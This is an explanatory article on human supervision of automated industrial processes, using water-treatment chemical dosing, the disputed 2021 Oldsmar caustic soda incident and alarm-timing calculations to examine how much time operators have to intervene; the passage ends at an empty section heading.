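# Human oversight of fast automated actions: intervention windows and alarms

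## How people supervise automated control systems

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process by itself while a person watches it, changes its targets and steps in when something goes wrong. Water works, refineries, pipelines and power grids run this way, as do a growing number of software systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). If the machine takes a wrong action or carries out a wrong instruction, the supervisor should catch the error and undo it before anyone is harmed. The time available to do this varies enormously between processes.

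Operational technology means computers and devices that sense or change something physical, rather than only handling information. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency NIST treats human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations. It also warns that people may be unable to meet a process's timing demands reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary. A plant can need both, sometimes within a single control loop.

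### A control loop that doses a chemical

Many water treatment plants add a small dose of sodium hydroxide (lye) to drinking water to raise its pH, making it less acidic and protecting the pipes from corrosion. A large dose can burn the skin and throat.

A sensor in the pipe measures the pH of the treated water. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value an operator has chosen, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction to an actuator, a device that acts on the process, which in this case is a small dosing pump. The pump speeds up or slows down, the pH changes, and the cycle repeats. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and other equipment.

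This is a closed loop, because the result feeds back into the next correction. In an open loop, the pump would run at a fixed setting whatever the pH, and in manual mode a person would make all the adjustments. According to NIST, control loops take from milliseconds to minutes to complete a cycle, and repeat it for as long as the process lasts. Nobody can check individual corrections at the faster end of that range. The operator follows the trend and chooses the setpoint.

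Control loops can also be nested. The pH loop may calculate a target dose, in milligrams of chemical per litre of water, which becomes the setpoint for a second loop that drives the pump. The Connecticut Department of Public Health, in its *Liquid Chemical Feed System Design and Installation Guidelines* (2008), recommends that plants pace the dose to the flow of water where the flow varies, and also adjust it automatically from readings such as pH, with a manual override. The department's formula for pounds of chemical per day multiplies the dose in milligrams per litre by 8.34 and by the flow in millions of gallons per day. A plant that treats two million gallons a day at 10 milligrams per litre therefore uses about 167 pounds. Nothing in the formula limits the dose, so if someone enters 100 instead of 10, the figure rises to about 1,670 pounds, provided the pump can deliver that much.

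Operators work from a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). It shows current and past readings, and operators use it to change setpoints and the controller's other parameters. The screen may be in a control centre far from the pump, connected by radio or telephone. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses a common model that sorts plant equipment into levels, with sensors and pumps at the bottom, PLCs one level up, and operators' screens above those. Readings pass up through the levels, and instructions pass back down.

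The operator's screen shows a number that a sensor measured and a programmable logic controller (PLC) passed on. A faulty sensor or an intruder on the network can leave a normal number on display while the dose is far from normal. Anyone else with access to the page where an operator corrects a dose can also use it to set a bad one. That worry drew wide attention in 2021, when officials in Oldsmar, Florida, said an operator had seen a caustic soda setpoint jump and had put it back. Others have since disputed that account.

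### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight often use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system produces no decision or action until the person contributes, for instance by approving it. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person stands outside it with the power to stop or change what it does. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction in a field study of people who check an AI system's work.

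If a second operator at the water works must confirm any new setpoint before the PLC accepts it, that operator is in the loop. Without such a rule, the new setpoint takes effect at once, and an operator who watches the screen is on the loop. If the operator steps away or stops paying attention, the confirmation rule keeps the dose where it was, whereas without it a wrong setpoint sends the wrong dose into the water.

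Baum and Laux discuss a well-known scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts if the person approves. At the next level up, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. The scale presents these as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux see a break between them. The break matters for safety because if the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at the first level but acts at the second. Designers also choose the length of the veto period, and they can make it too short for anybody to read the request.

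A person who approves every request out of habit still meets the definition of a human in the loop. Faas and colleagues write that such routine approval provides no oversight at all, because they define oversight as requiring a person who is prepared and actually able to monitor and intervene. Their conclusion rests on that definition rather than on a count of missed errors, and a bored approver presumably catches some. Even so, it weakens the assumption that a mandatory approval step must be the safer design. Baum and Laux argue that someone who monitors properly from outside the loop may protect people better than someone who only clicks "approve".

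People on the loop also differ in whether they watch in real time, when they can still change the outcome, or read the logs later, when they can only improve the next one. Faas and colleagues followed this later kind of review for three months, as eight university tutors read anonymised logs of finished conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on what the assistant had done wrong. Baum and Laux point out that nobody can intervene in an action as fast as a car's emergency braking, though a person may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. A cap on the caustic soda dose also lets a person exercise control in advance, so they need not be watching when something goes wrong.

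The same person is often both in the loop and on the loop. An operator who types in a setpoint is in the loop for that decision and on the loop for every pump adjustment that follows. Baum and Laux consider this a risk because people have less critical distance from a process they take part in. If a plant cannot spare a second person for live monitoring, they suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

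### The usual order of safeguards

A well-designed plant has safeguards besides its operator, and engineers arrange them so that each deals with problems the earlier ones let through.

The first safeguard is the physical limits of the equipment. If a pump cannot deliver a dangerous dose, nobody has to watch for one. Where the pump has to be larger, a designer can restrict the supply instead. The Connecticut Department of Public Health recommends that large plants feed from a day tank that holds at most 30 hours' worth of chemical at the average dose. Staff refill it from the bulk tank through a "deadman" switch or valve, which stops the transfer when they let go. A runaway pump can then empty only the day tank, which limits the total amount of chemical released but not the speed. A pump running at ten times the average rate would still empty a full day tank into the water in three hours.

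Next, an automatic control loop absorbs ordinary disturbances, such as a change in the river's acidity, and keeps the process within its normal operating limits. If the process goes outside those limits, an alarm calls the operator. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, most alarms are meant to let operators correct problems early, so that emergency systems have to act less often.

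If the operator does not succeed, an interlock acts automatically. Water engineers commonly use "interlock" for two devices that HSE distinguishes. A trip detects that the process has gone beyond its safe operating limits and brings it to a safe state, while an interlock in the strict sense blocks an action that could start a hazard, whether an operator or the control system ordered it. Connecticut's guidelines include an example of each. A flow switch prevents the dosing pump from running when no water is moving, and the chemical feed shuts down automatically when a reading such as pH goes too high or too low. The department exempts chlorination from that automatic shutdown, presumably because water without disinfectant is also dangerous.

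Physical containment comes last. Relief valves let off excess pressure, and a walled basin, or bund, catches leaks. The Connecticut Department of Public Health asks for a basin that can hold at least 110 percent of the largest tank's volume. A basin keeps a spill from spreading, but it cannot contain caustic soda that has already dissolved in the drinking water. The nearest equivalent for contaminated water is a storage tank or a valve that keeps the water from reaching customers.

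In principle, this gives five chances to stop an accident, but real plants may have fewer because safeguards can share parts. If one pH sensor supplies the controller, the alarm and the automatic shutdown, a fault in that sensor can defeat all three. HSE therefore asks designers to keep protective systems sufficiently independent of the control system and of one another.

### The intervention window

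The intervention window is the time from a wrong action until the last moment at which an operator's correction can still prevent the harm. In the dosing example, it opens when the wrong setpoint takes effect. It closes before the overdosed water reaches a tap, possibly well before, because restoring the setpoint slows the pump but the chemical already in the pipe keeps travelling. Engineers can estimate the window's length from the plant's flow, pipes and tanks.

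Part of the intervention window passes before anyone knows that something is wrong, and alarms are meant to shorten this delay. In engineering, an alarm is a signal that alerts an operator to an abnormal condition requiring a timely response, so a light showing that a pump is running is not an alarm. HSE advises plants not to raise alarms for matters that do not deserve an operator's attention.

A command alarm sounds when an instruction is outside set limits, before the physical process has changed. For example, if someone at a water treatment plant enters a chemical dose of 100 where the limit is 20, the alarm sounds at once. A process alarm sounds when a measured physical value, such as the pH of the treated water, crosses a threshold. In this example, it can sound only after the pump has sped up, the chemical has mixed with the water and the mixture has reached the sensor.

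Command alarms therefore sound earlier than process alarms, but they detect fewer problems. They miss a pump that sticks at full speed or a delivery of chemical at the wrong strength, because neither involves a suspicious command. A process alarm can detect both. An intruder who knows the command limits can also avoid setting off a command alarm by staying just inside them.

### What the person must be able to do

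Supervision can prevent harm only if the person notices the wrong action in time, decides correctly in time, and has a working way to correct it. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Whether operators notice a problem depends on the screen, the alarm and whether anyone is paying attention to them. Problems become harder to notice as the automation takes on more tasks. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI systems that directly influence plant control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

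An operator can make the wrong decision even when the alarm is prompt. A high pH reading may mean an overdose or a failing sensor. If the operator blames the sensor for a real overdose, the overdose continues. An operator who makes the opposite mistake may shut off treatment that the water needs.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to correct a system, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. They warn that people who have the responsibility without that control provide only an illusion of human control. HSE's industrial guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, likewise counts the equipment through which the operator acts as part of the alarm function, along with the sensor, the alarm and the operator's response. At the water works, that equipment might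 be the setpoint field on the screen or, if the screen no longer controls the pump, a switch on the pump itself that somebody has to walk to.

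## The Oldsmar water plant incident of 2021

On 5 February 2021, the caustic soda setpoint at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,100, and an operator changed it back. Officials announced that the operator had stopped a hacker. Two years later, the city's former manager said that the same operator had probably made the change himself by accident. The lessons for human oversight depend on which account is right, and investigators have not published the evidence that would settle it.

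### The first official account

Oldsmar is a city of about 15,000 people near Tampa. Its plant filters brackish groundwater and can treat two million gallons a day, according to the engineering society ASCE. Authorised staff could use the plant's computers remotely through TeamViewer, a program that shows one computer's screen on another and lets the remote user control the mouse.

Pinellas County Sheriff Bob Gualtieri described the events at a news conference on Monday 8 February, and his office's written release of the same day, *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), gives the times of the two connections. At about 8:00 on Friday 5 February, an operator saw that someone had connected remotely to the computer he was monitoring. He "didn't think much of it", Gualtieri said, because supervisors often connected remotely. At about 13:30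 a remote user connected again, stayed for three to five minutes, opened several functions on the screen and raised the setpoint to 11,100. The operator immediately lowered it. The city called the sheriff's office at 16:17, nearly three hours later, according to an incident report cited by ProPublica.

"Immediately" does not establish how long the wrong setpoint stood. Good Morning America quotes Gualtieri as saying that the operator restored the level after the intruder left the system, but he did not say when the intruder changed it. The wrong setpoint could have stood for several minutes if the intruder entered it early in the session and the operator waited for the session to end, or for only seconds if the intruder entered it last.

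Reports also disagree on some details. ProPublica gives the higher setpoint as 1,100, but several outlets quote the sheriff as saying 11,100. Krebs on Security (2021), a computer security news site, repeats an early newspaper report that a supervisor working remotely saw the change, whereas the sheriff's release credits a plant operator. The second disagreement matters more because a remote supervisor would have been a second person monitoring the plant.

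On 11 February the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two cybersecurity bodies issued a joint advisory, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021). It attributed the change to "unidentified cyber actors" who had probably exploited poor password security and an outdated operating system. ProPublica also found that the city had replaced TeamViewer six months earlier but never disconnected it, that all the plant's computers shared one password, and that there was no firewall between the controls and the internet. An intruder could easily have got in, so the sheriff's account was believable, but these weaknesses did not confirm it.

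Later documents gave this account more authority but added little evidence. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, treats the incident as an attack and sorts the intruder's actions into six techniques. The laboratory worked from public reports, so its analysis does not independently confirm them.

### The safeguards that officials named

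Officials said the public would have been safe even if the operator had missed the change. In KPBS's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water*, Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, said a higher dose would raise the pH, which "would have been an alarm throughout the entire system". In a local news report reproduced by ccinfo.nl, Gualtieri said the plant checks water before releasing it and that the overdosed water would have needed 24 to 36 hours "to hit the water supply system".

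The sheriff did not explain the estimate of 24 to 36 hours, which depends on the plant's flow and how much water its tanks held. He also did not make clear whether water would "hit the water supply system" when it left the plant or when it came out of a tap. ProPublica and KPBS both took him to mean when it reached customers. If he meant when it left the plant, the water would have taken somewhat longer to reach customers, but once it had left, staff could no longer have stopped it simply by holding it back.

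Nobody has suggested that a pH alarm sounded. According to the CISA advisory, staff corrected the dose before the control software detected the change and raised an alarm. Braithwaite's statement about the alarms was therefore a prediction, whether a hacker or an employee changed the dose. The prediction is plausible. In an early technical analysis, *Visibility, Monitoring, and Critical Infrastructure Security*, the security company DomainTools judged the change so extreme that other controls or alarms would almost certainly have reacted. But officials did not say at what pH the alarms were set to sound, when anyone had last tested them, or who would have responded.

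Mark Montgomery, who directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, asked ProPublica why hackers who could break into the lye controls could not also break into the alarm system. His objection holds only if there was an intruder and the alarms ran on the same network as the dosing controls, which officials never made clear. The check before release is also untested, and Gualtieri did not say whether a person or an instrument does it, or how often.

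The advisory's wording also suggests that the plant had no command alarm on the caustic soda setpoint. Such an alarm would have sounded as soon as the software accepted 11,100, before the operator could have acted. Braithwaite mentioned only pH alarms, which are process alarms. Until the water itself changed, detection therefore probably depended on somebody looking at the screen.

### The later accounts

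Doubts about the hacking story emerged within a day of the news conference. On 9 February, WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, published *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021). It noted that investigators had not disclosed a location or internet address for the supposed intruder, and asked whether an authorised user might have meant to change the dose from 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the trailing zeros.

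The digits fit this idea, since typing 111 over only the first digit of 100 gives 11100, as does typing two stray 1s in front of the existing 100. An intruder in a hurry could have made either mistake, so the digits make a slip easier to imagine but don't show who made it. WaterISAC put its suggestion as a question and offered no evidence from the plant.

Braithwaite, who had stood near the sheriff at the news conference, made the largest revision to the story. On 20 March 2023, when he was no longer city manager, he told a panel of the American Society for Public Administration that the affair was a "non-event". Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* reports his remarks. He said that after a four-month investigation the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and thought the employee praised for catching the change had probably been "banging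 on his keyboard". FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago* quotes him as saying that this had sent the program "through some of its tabs". The employee had corrected the dose within two minutes.

According to the Tampa Bay Times, Braithwaite also explained that after the employee reported the change, detectives learned that the plant's five computers had a remote connection for a consultant. They assumed that someone had used it to attack the plant. Braithwaite thought the employee probably hadn't realised what he had done, and the city did not dismiss him.

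In April 2023, when reporters asked about Braithwaite's remarks, the FBI's local office told the Tampa Bay Times that the investigation had been unable to confirm "a targeted cyber intrusion" as the cause. The FBI thus no longer supported the first account, but its statement doesn't mention an employee or a keyboard, and it doesn't rule out an intruder who came across the plant by chance. ABC Action News nevertheless reported that the FBI, too, now thought an employee had probably caused the incident. The only public evidence that the FBI reached that conclusion is Braithwaite's account of what its officials told him. The Tampa Bay Times asked the FBI when the investigation had ended and why the bureau had not disclosed its findings, but got no answer. The sheriff's office told WTSP that its own investigation was still open.

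Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, wrote in the trade publication Control Global some time after June 2023 that someone with remote access mistyped the value and the operator caught the mistake. He doesn't say how he knows this. He agrees with Braithwaite that it wasn't an attack, but differs in saying that two people were involved.

| Account | Who puts it forward | Who entered 11,100 | Who corrected it |
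|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Sheriff Gualtieri, 2021 | An outside intruder | The operator |
| Slip by an authorised remote user | WaterISAC, as a question; Weiss, as fact | A colleague or contractor | The operator |
| Slip at the plant | Braithwaite, citing the FBI | The operator | The same operator |
| No confirmed targeted intrusion | FBI, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these versions explains everything. Gualtieri said that network logs supported the operator's story, according to Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?* (2021), although no outside auditor had confirmed this. Braithwaite said the FBI found no sign of access from outside. Both statements could be true if the remote user was a colleague, which would favour Weiss's version. If the operator did it all himself, the three-to-five-minute remote session he reported seeing is still unexplained. He may have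 misread his screen, or the first account may have combined a routine remote login with an unrelated mistake. The logs might settle the matter, but neither the city nor the investigators have released them.

Official documents have been updated unevenly. The current version of the joint advisory on CISA's website includes the FBI's sentence, though its list of revisions ends in February 2021. The page still opens with the statement that unidentified actors gained unauthorised access. MITRE's *Oldsmar Treatment Plant Intrusion*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, is now marked as deprecated, with no reason given.

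By the time the doubts became public, the first account had already influenced policy. CISA's director cited Oldsmar at a budget hearing in 2022, and an EPA official cited it when announcing new cybersecurity rules for water utilities in March 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. Braithwaite recalled that other city managers thanked him because their requests for security money were now approved quickly. The money may have been well spent even if the story was wrong, since attacks on water utilities do happen. *Federal agency warns of growing cyber threat to water systems* (Miller, 2026) reports a national advisory issued after incidents at several utilities in Minnesota.

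### Whether the pump could have delivered the dose

A setpoint of 11,100 parts per million corresponds to water that is about 1.1 percent caustic soda. Water that strong can damage skin and cause potentially deadly injuries to the gut, according to Scientific American's *How Hackers Tried to Add Dangerous Lye into a City's Water Supply*. The public accounts do not give the dosing pump's capacity, so the evidence on whether the plant could have produced such water consists of expert opinion and arithmetic.

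Weiss told Krebs on Security in 2021 that the system "isn't capable of going up by a factor of 100", and the site reported that the other specialists it interviewed, about half a dozen in all, agreed. He later called the value far outside the equipment's range, but he cited no pump specification either time. In a comment below Schneier on Security's *Attack against Florida Water Treatment Facility* (2021), an anonymous reader who claims to work in the industry gives a reason. The reader says that designers size dosing pumps to deliver a modest multiple of what the plant needs at maximum flow, perhaps twice as much. An unsigned comment is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound, since a utility gains nothing by buying a pump a hundred times too large.

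The Connecticut formula from the previous section gives approximate quantities, since one part per million in water is very nearly one milligram per litre. At the plant's full two million gallons a day, a dose of 100 parts per million uses about 1,670 pounds of caustic soda daily, and a dose of 11,100 would use about 185,000 pounds, or more than 90 US tons. If the plant bought caustic soda as a 50 percent solution, a common strength that contains roughly 6.4 pounds of the chemical per gallon, the pump would have to go from about 11 gallons an hour to about 1,200. At a lower water flow both pumping rates would be smaller, but the higher one would still be 111 times the lower.

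The supply of sodium hydroxide would also run short. If Oldsmar had a day tank holding a 30-hour supply, as Connecticut recommends, a pump running at 111 times its normal rate would empty it in about 16 minutes. None of the accounts mentions whether the plant had one.

The plant almost certainly could not have delivered the dose on the screen, but it could still have delivered a harmful one. A pump given a setpoint it cannot reach will probably run as fast as it can, and at twice its normal rate it would add another 100 parts per million. In pure water, that extra caustic soda would raise the pH to a strongly alkaline 11.4 or so, though dissolved minerals and carbon dioxide in the plant's water would neutralise some of it. According to the Tampa Bay Times, water-quality experts did not expect anyone to die even if the change had gone uncorrected. They may well have been right, but drinking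 water should meet a stricter standard than that.

CISA and its partners recommend in the joint advisory that utilities limit the size of chemical pumps so that an intruder who takes control of one cannot raise the pH to dangerous levels. This general advice doesn't establish that Oldsmar's pump was small enough. A size limit protects people without an operator's help only if the pump's maximum output is safe at the plant's lowest water flow, because the same amount of chemical is more concentrated in less water.

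All the accounts agree that the control software accepted the value, whatever the pump could do. Idaho National Laboratory partly explains this by noting that the brackish groundwater varies in its chemistry, so operators need a wide range of doses. That could justify allowing several times the normal dose, but hardly 111 times. Weiss calls the missing limit a significant design flaw and says a properly designed system would have refused the value. A limit would have blocked it whether it came from a hacker, a careless colleague or a stray keystroke, even if no one was watching.

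Weiss adds that the system should have logged who entered the value and when. But all the computers shared one password, so even a good log might have identified only the machine, and the poor security that made an attack plausible may also have made one harder to rule out.

### What the operator's correction is evidence of

If an outsider changed the setpoint, the operator supervising the process noticed the change and reversed it. This interpretation gives the strongest support for human oversight, but it includes a failure as well as a success. The operator had seen the morning login and let it pass because it looked like every other remote login. He recognised a problem five and a half hours later, when someone changed the dose as he watched.

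The change that afternoon was about as easy to catch and reverse as an attacker could have made it. DomainTools points out that it was enormous, that it came during working hours, and that the intruder did not try to hide it. The company contrasts this with Stuxnet, malicious software that replayed recordings of normal operation to the plant's monitoring systems while it did damage, and with a 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies in which the attackers locked staff out of their workstations. Oldsmar's operator could still see and change the true setpoint. His success is weak evidence that he would have caught a change from 100 to 150 on a night shift, or one that the screen concealed.

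If a colleague or contractor mistyped the number while connected remotely, the operator still caught someone else's error, so the case remains an example of independent detection. In that case, he may well have been right that morning to assume the remote user was a member of staff.

Braithwaite's version changes the lesson most. In his account, only the person who made the error detected it, and no alarm had yet sounded. Someone who has just pressed the wrong keys is already at the right screen, probably with the right page open, and is unusually well placed to notice the result. Systems should make it easy for people to correct their own slips, but such a correction does not show that a supervisor with other work to do would notice a wrong action by someone else or by a machine.

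Braithwaite thought the employee probably did not know that he had caused the change. If so, he noticed a value he could not explain, restored the correct one, and misunderstood where the wrong one had come from. This did not harm the water, because returning the setpoint to 100 was the right response whoever had changed it. Operators cannot always correct a problem without diagnosing it. If the pH had risen unexpectedly while the setpoint was normal, the operator would have needed to find the cause first.

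Even in the most favourable account, Oldsmar is a single success, and the public heard of it only because the sheriff chose to hold a news conference. Krebs on Security noted at the time that federal law did not require water utilities to report such incidents. Nobody can therefore compare Oldsmar with the incidents that operators missed, or use it to estimate how often operators catch them.

The operator also had plenty of time to respond, if the officials were right about the tanks. The sheriff said the water would have taken at least 24 hours to reach the supply. If the operator had taken five minutes, the longer estimate for the remote session, he would have used less than half a percent of that time.

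## How much time there is to intervene

The sheriff's estimate of 24 to 36 hours at Oldsmar was a process safety time, meaning the time from a wrong action until the harm if no person or system intervenes. An operator rarely has all of that time, because the intervention window is only what remains after subtracting the time the process takes to respond to a correction.

### The time budget

Suppose that water takes an hour to flow through a pipe from a dosing pump to the first customer's tap, with no tank along the way where it could mix. If someone sets a harmful dose at noon, harmful water reaches the tap at one o'clock, so the process safety time is an hour. An operator restores the setpoint at ten past twelve, but the ten minutes' worth of overdosed water already in the pipe still starts to arrive at full strength at one o'clock. The correction also takes an hour to reach the tap, so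 an operator who can change only the setpoint has an intervention window of one hour minus one hour, or zero.

The general rule is:

intervention window = process safety time − process response time

The process response time runs from the correction until the process stops moving towards harm. The operator succeeds if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ intervention window

Both sides of this inequality count time from the moment of the wrong action, so the time to notice includes any delay before an alarm sounds or a reading changes.

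The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates the same time budget differently in its 2022 guidance on estimating human error. It counts the time available from the cue, such as an alarm, until the action would no longer help. It compares this with the time required, which covers thinking, acting and waiting for the plant to reach the desired condition. For example, starting to cool a reactor is quick, but the NRC also counts the much longer time the reactor takes to cool. The rule above instead subtracts this process response from the time available. Both methods are sound, but an analyst who mixes them may count the process response twice or, more dangerously, leave it out.

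Engineers can use simulation to find the intervention window in a complicated plant. In *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (2009), Prošek, Mavko and Čepin modelled a pressurised water reactor to find the latest moment when an operator could act and still prevent core damage. In one case, the reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater and the operator had to start the auxiliary supply by hand. The simulation includes the reactor's response to the late action, so the time for that response doesn't need to be subtracted from the window. In the three cases they studied, operators had more time than they needed. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an American standard, covers how plants should calculate, validate and document such time limits.

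### Allowable response time in the alarm standards

Two closely related standards govern alarms in the process industries: the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, which the International Electrotechnical Commission adapted from it. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) uses the term "allowable response time" for the operator's limit. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a safety consultancy's introduction to ISA-18.2, calls it the "maximum time to respond". According to exida, the operator must detect, diagnose and respond early enough for the process to react before it crosses the consequence threshold, the point at which the harm begins. The limit therefore already allows for the process response, and it relates to the intervention window as follows:

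allowable response time = intervention window − time until the alarm sounds

Other terms in this field are easy to confuse, so two plants that both report "20 minutes" may be measuring different intervals. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes an international safety standard that measures process safety time from the original failure. The paper's own formula measures it from when the process reaches the alarm threshold, which gives a shorter time for the same plant. EEMUA, a British-based association of equipment users, defines *Alarm Response Time* as the delay between the process becoming abnormal and the alarm starting, not the time the operator takes to respond.

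### A worked example: one error in two tanks

The plant in this example is imaginary and does not represent Oldsmar's. A pump doses caustic soda into a fully mixed tank. The tank's residence time, T, which is its volume divided by the flow through it, is 10 hours. In a plant that treats a million gallons a day, such a tank would hold about 417,000 gallons.

In this example, the water contains 100 parts per million (ppm) of caustic soda when someone raises the dose to 11,100 ppm. We assume that the pump can deliver this dose, though Oldsmar's almost certainly could not. We also assume that a process alarm sounds at 200 ppm and that harm begins at 1,000 ppm. These thresholds are round numbers that simplify the arithmetic and have no basis in toxicology.

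The concentration in the tank, C, rises at a rate proportional to the difference between the incoming water and the water already there:

dC/dt = (11,100 − C) / T

Starting from 100 ppm, the concentration after time t is:

C(t) = 100 + 11,000 × (1 − e^(−t/T))

Rearranging this gives the time at which the tank reaches any chosen concentration:

t = T × ln(11,000 / (11,100 − C))

After three minutes the concentration in the tank is about 155 ppm, and no process alarm has sounded. The concentration reaches the alarm threshold after 5.5 minutes and the harm threshold after 51. In a fully mixed tank, it starts to fall as soon as the normal dose resumes, although the tank may take much longer to recover. The process response time is therefore zero, and the intervention window is the full 51 minutes.

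A tank of about 6,900 gallons would refill in 10 minutes at the same flow. All the times in the formula are proportional to T, so times that were minutes for the larger tank are seconds for this one.

| | Large tank (T = 10 hours) | Small tank (T = 10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Command alarm sounds | At once | At once |
| Process alarm sounds, at 200 ppm | After 5.5 minutes | After 5.5 seconds |
| Harm begins, at 1,000 ppm | After 51 minutes | After 51 seconds |
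| Time left after the process alarm | 46 minutes | 46 seconds |
| Operator who needs 10 minutes | Succeeds | Fails |

If the operator's correction takes effect 10 minutes after the process alarm, the large tank is at about 380 ppm and the small tank is above 7,000 ppm, seven times the harm threshold. Training might make the operator somewhat faster, but it is very unlikely to cut the response time from 10 minutes to 46 seconds.

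The time available also depends on the size of the error. If someone sets 1,100 ppm instead of 11,100, the large tank takes about an hour to reach the alarm threshold and 23 hours to reach 1,000 ppm. If the pump can deliver no more than twice the normal dose, the concentration levels off just below 200 ppm and never reaches either threshold.

When engineers estimate the time between alarm and harm, they often start by assuming a constant rate of change. Akintoye and Harrow's formula divides the difference between the hazardous value and the alarm threshold by that rate. The concentration in the large tank initially rises by about 18 ppm a minute, so the formula gives 44 minutes, against an exact figure of 46. The estimate errs on the safe side because the rise gradually slows. For a process that speeds up, such as an overheating chemical reaction, the same method could dangerously overestimate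 the time available. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check their estimates against a simulation of the plant.

Akintoye and Harrow applied this method to a distillation column in the design for a plant making para-xylene, an industrial chemical. In one of three simulations, a closed valve made the column's pressure climb from an alarm threshold of 0.9 bar towards a design limit of 5.3 bar. The other two simulated a rising temperature and a falling liquid level. In all three, the time from the alarm to the limit was short, like the small tank's, and well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as a minimum for safety alarms. They concluded that none of these alarms could serve as an effective safety layer.

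### When each alarm starts the operator's clock

A command alarm on the setpoint sounds as soon as someone enters 11,100, which gives the operator of the large tank the full 51 minutes, compared with 46 for a process alarm. An operator who needs 10 minutes to intervene has enough time in the large tank and too little in the small one, whichever alarm is used. For this operator, the choice of alarm changes the outcome only if the tank's residence time is between about 117 and 131 minutes.

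That range is narrow because the example puts the pump right beside the tank. Suppose instead that the chemical takes five minutes to reach the tank through a pipe. The harm and any correction are both delayed by five minutes, so the intervention window does not change. The command alarm still sounds at once, but the process alarm in the large tank now sounds after 10.5 minutes, leaving only 41 minutes to intervene. For an operator who needs 10 minutes, the choice of alarm now matters for residence times from about 117 to 197 minutes. With the small tank, a pipe delay of 46 seconds would hold back the process alarm until it was too late to correct the dose.

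Designers sometimes build a delay into an alarm. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a white paper from a maker of control systems, describes an "on delay", a wait after the reading crosses the threshold that keeps brief fluctuations from setting off the alarm. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) includes delay times among the settings that designers choose for each alarm. A one-minute delay would make little difference to the large tank, but in the small one the alarm would sound 14 seconds after harm began.

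A command alarm may also shorten diagnosis, because it can identify which setpoint changed. For faults it misses, such as a stuck pump, the operator has only the time left after the process alarm.

### Designing the window around the operator

Designers can also run the calculation backwards, by first deciding how long the operator needs and then placing the alarm to allow that time. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group does this in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after a tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield oil depot. Its example is a tank 20 metres tall that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level can rise four centimetres a minute.

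An automatic trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, so the group places it eight centimetres below the top, at 19.92 metres. The group allows five minutes from the operator's alarm until the flow stops, so it places that alarm another 20 centimetres down, at 19.72 metres. It adds that the tank may need extra room in case the level surges during filling or the fuel expands after the flow stops.

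Five minutes is much less than EEMUA's minimum of 20 to 30 minutes. Allowing 20 minutes would put the alarm at 19.12 metres and give up another 300 cubic metres, or 3 percent of the tank's capacity. In the dosing example, lowering the alarm threshold from 200 to 150 ppm would gain less than three minutes, even in the large tank, and would probably cause more false alarms. Doubling the tank's volume would double the window. A smaller pump would also lengthen the window, and costs less than a tank.

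A window equal to the operator's median response time is too short, because about half of all responses take longer. The NRC describes a method for estimating this variation, based on data on actions in nuclear control rooms. Under that method, an operator with a median of 10 minutes would need about 16 minutes or more in one case out of 20. With only a process alarm, the tank's residence time would have to be about 3.5 hours to give the operator 16 minutes, compared with 2 hours 11 minutes to give 10.

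The time available is uncertain too, since flows and starting conditions vary. In another NRC example, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. With a moderate spread in both, the crew runs out of time in about 0.3 percent of cases. If the analyst treats the 30 minutes as exact, the figure drops to 0.013 percent. If the analyst keeps the spread but assumes a different statistical distribution for the time available, it rises to 2.5 percent. The same ten-minute margin can look very safe or rather doubtful, depending on how often the analyst expects unusually short windows. These figures cover only crews that work at a normal pace and run out of time. The NRC estimates the chance of a wrong diagnosis or action separately.

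It is also prudent to budget time to check that the correction worked. The NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires includes instruments that let operators verify that an action had the expected result. If the action worked, the check doesn't have to fit inside the window, but if it failed, the operator needs time to try again. The two minutes that the Process Safety Leadership Group allows for its automatic trip include time to close another valve from the control room if the trip fails.

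### Which harm to count

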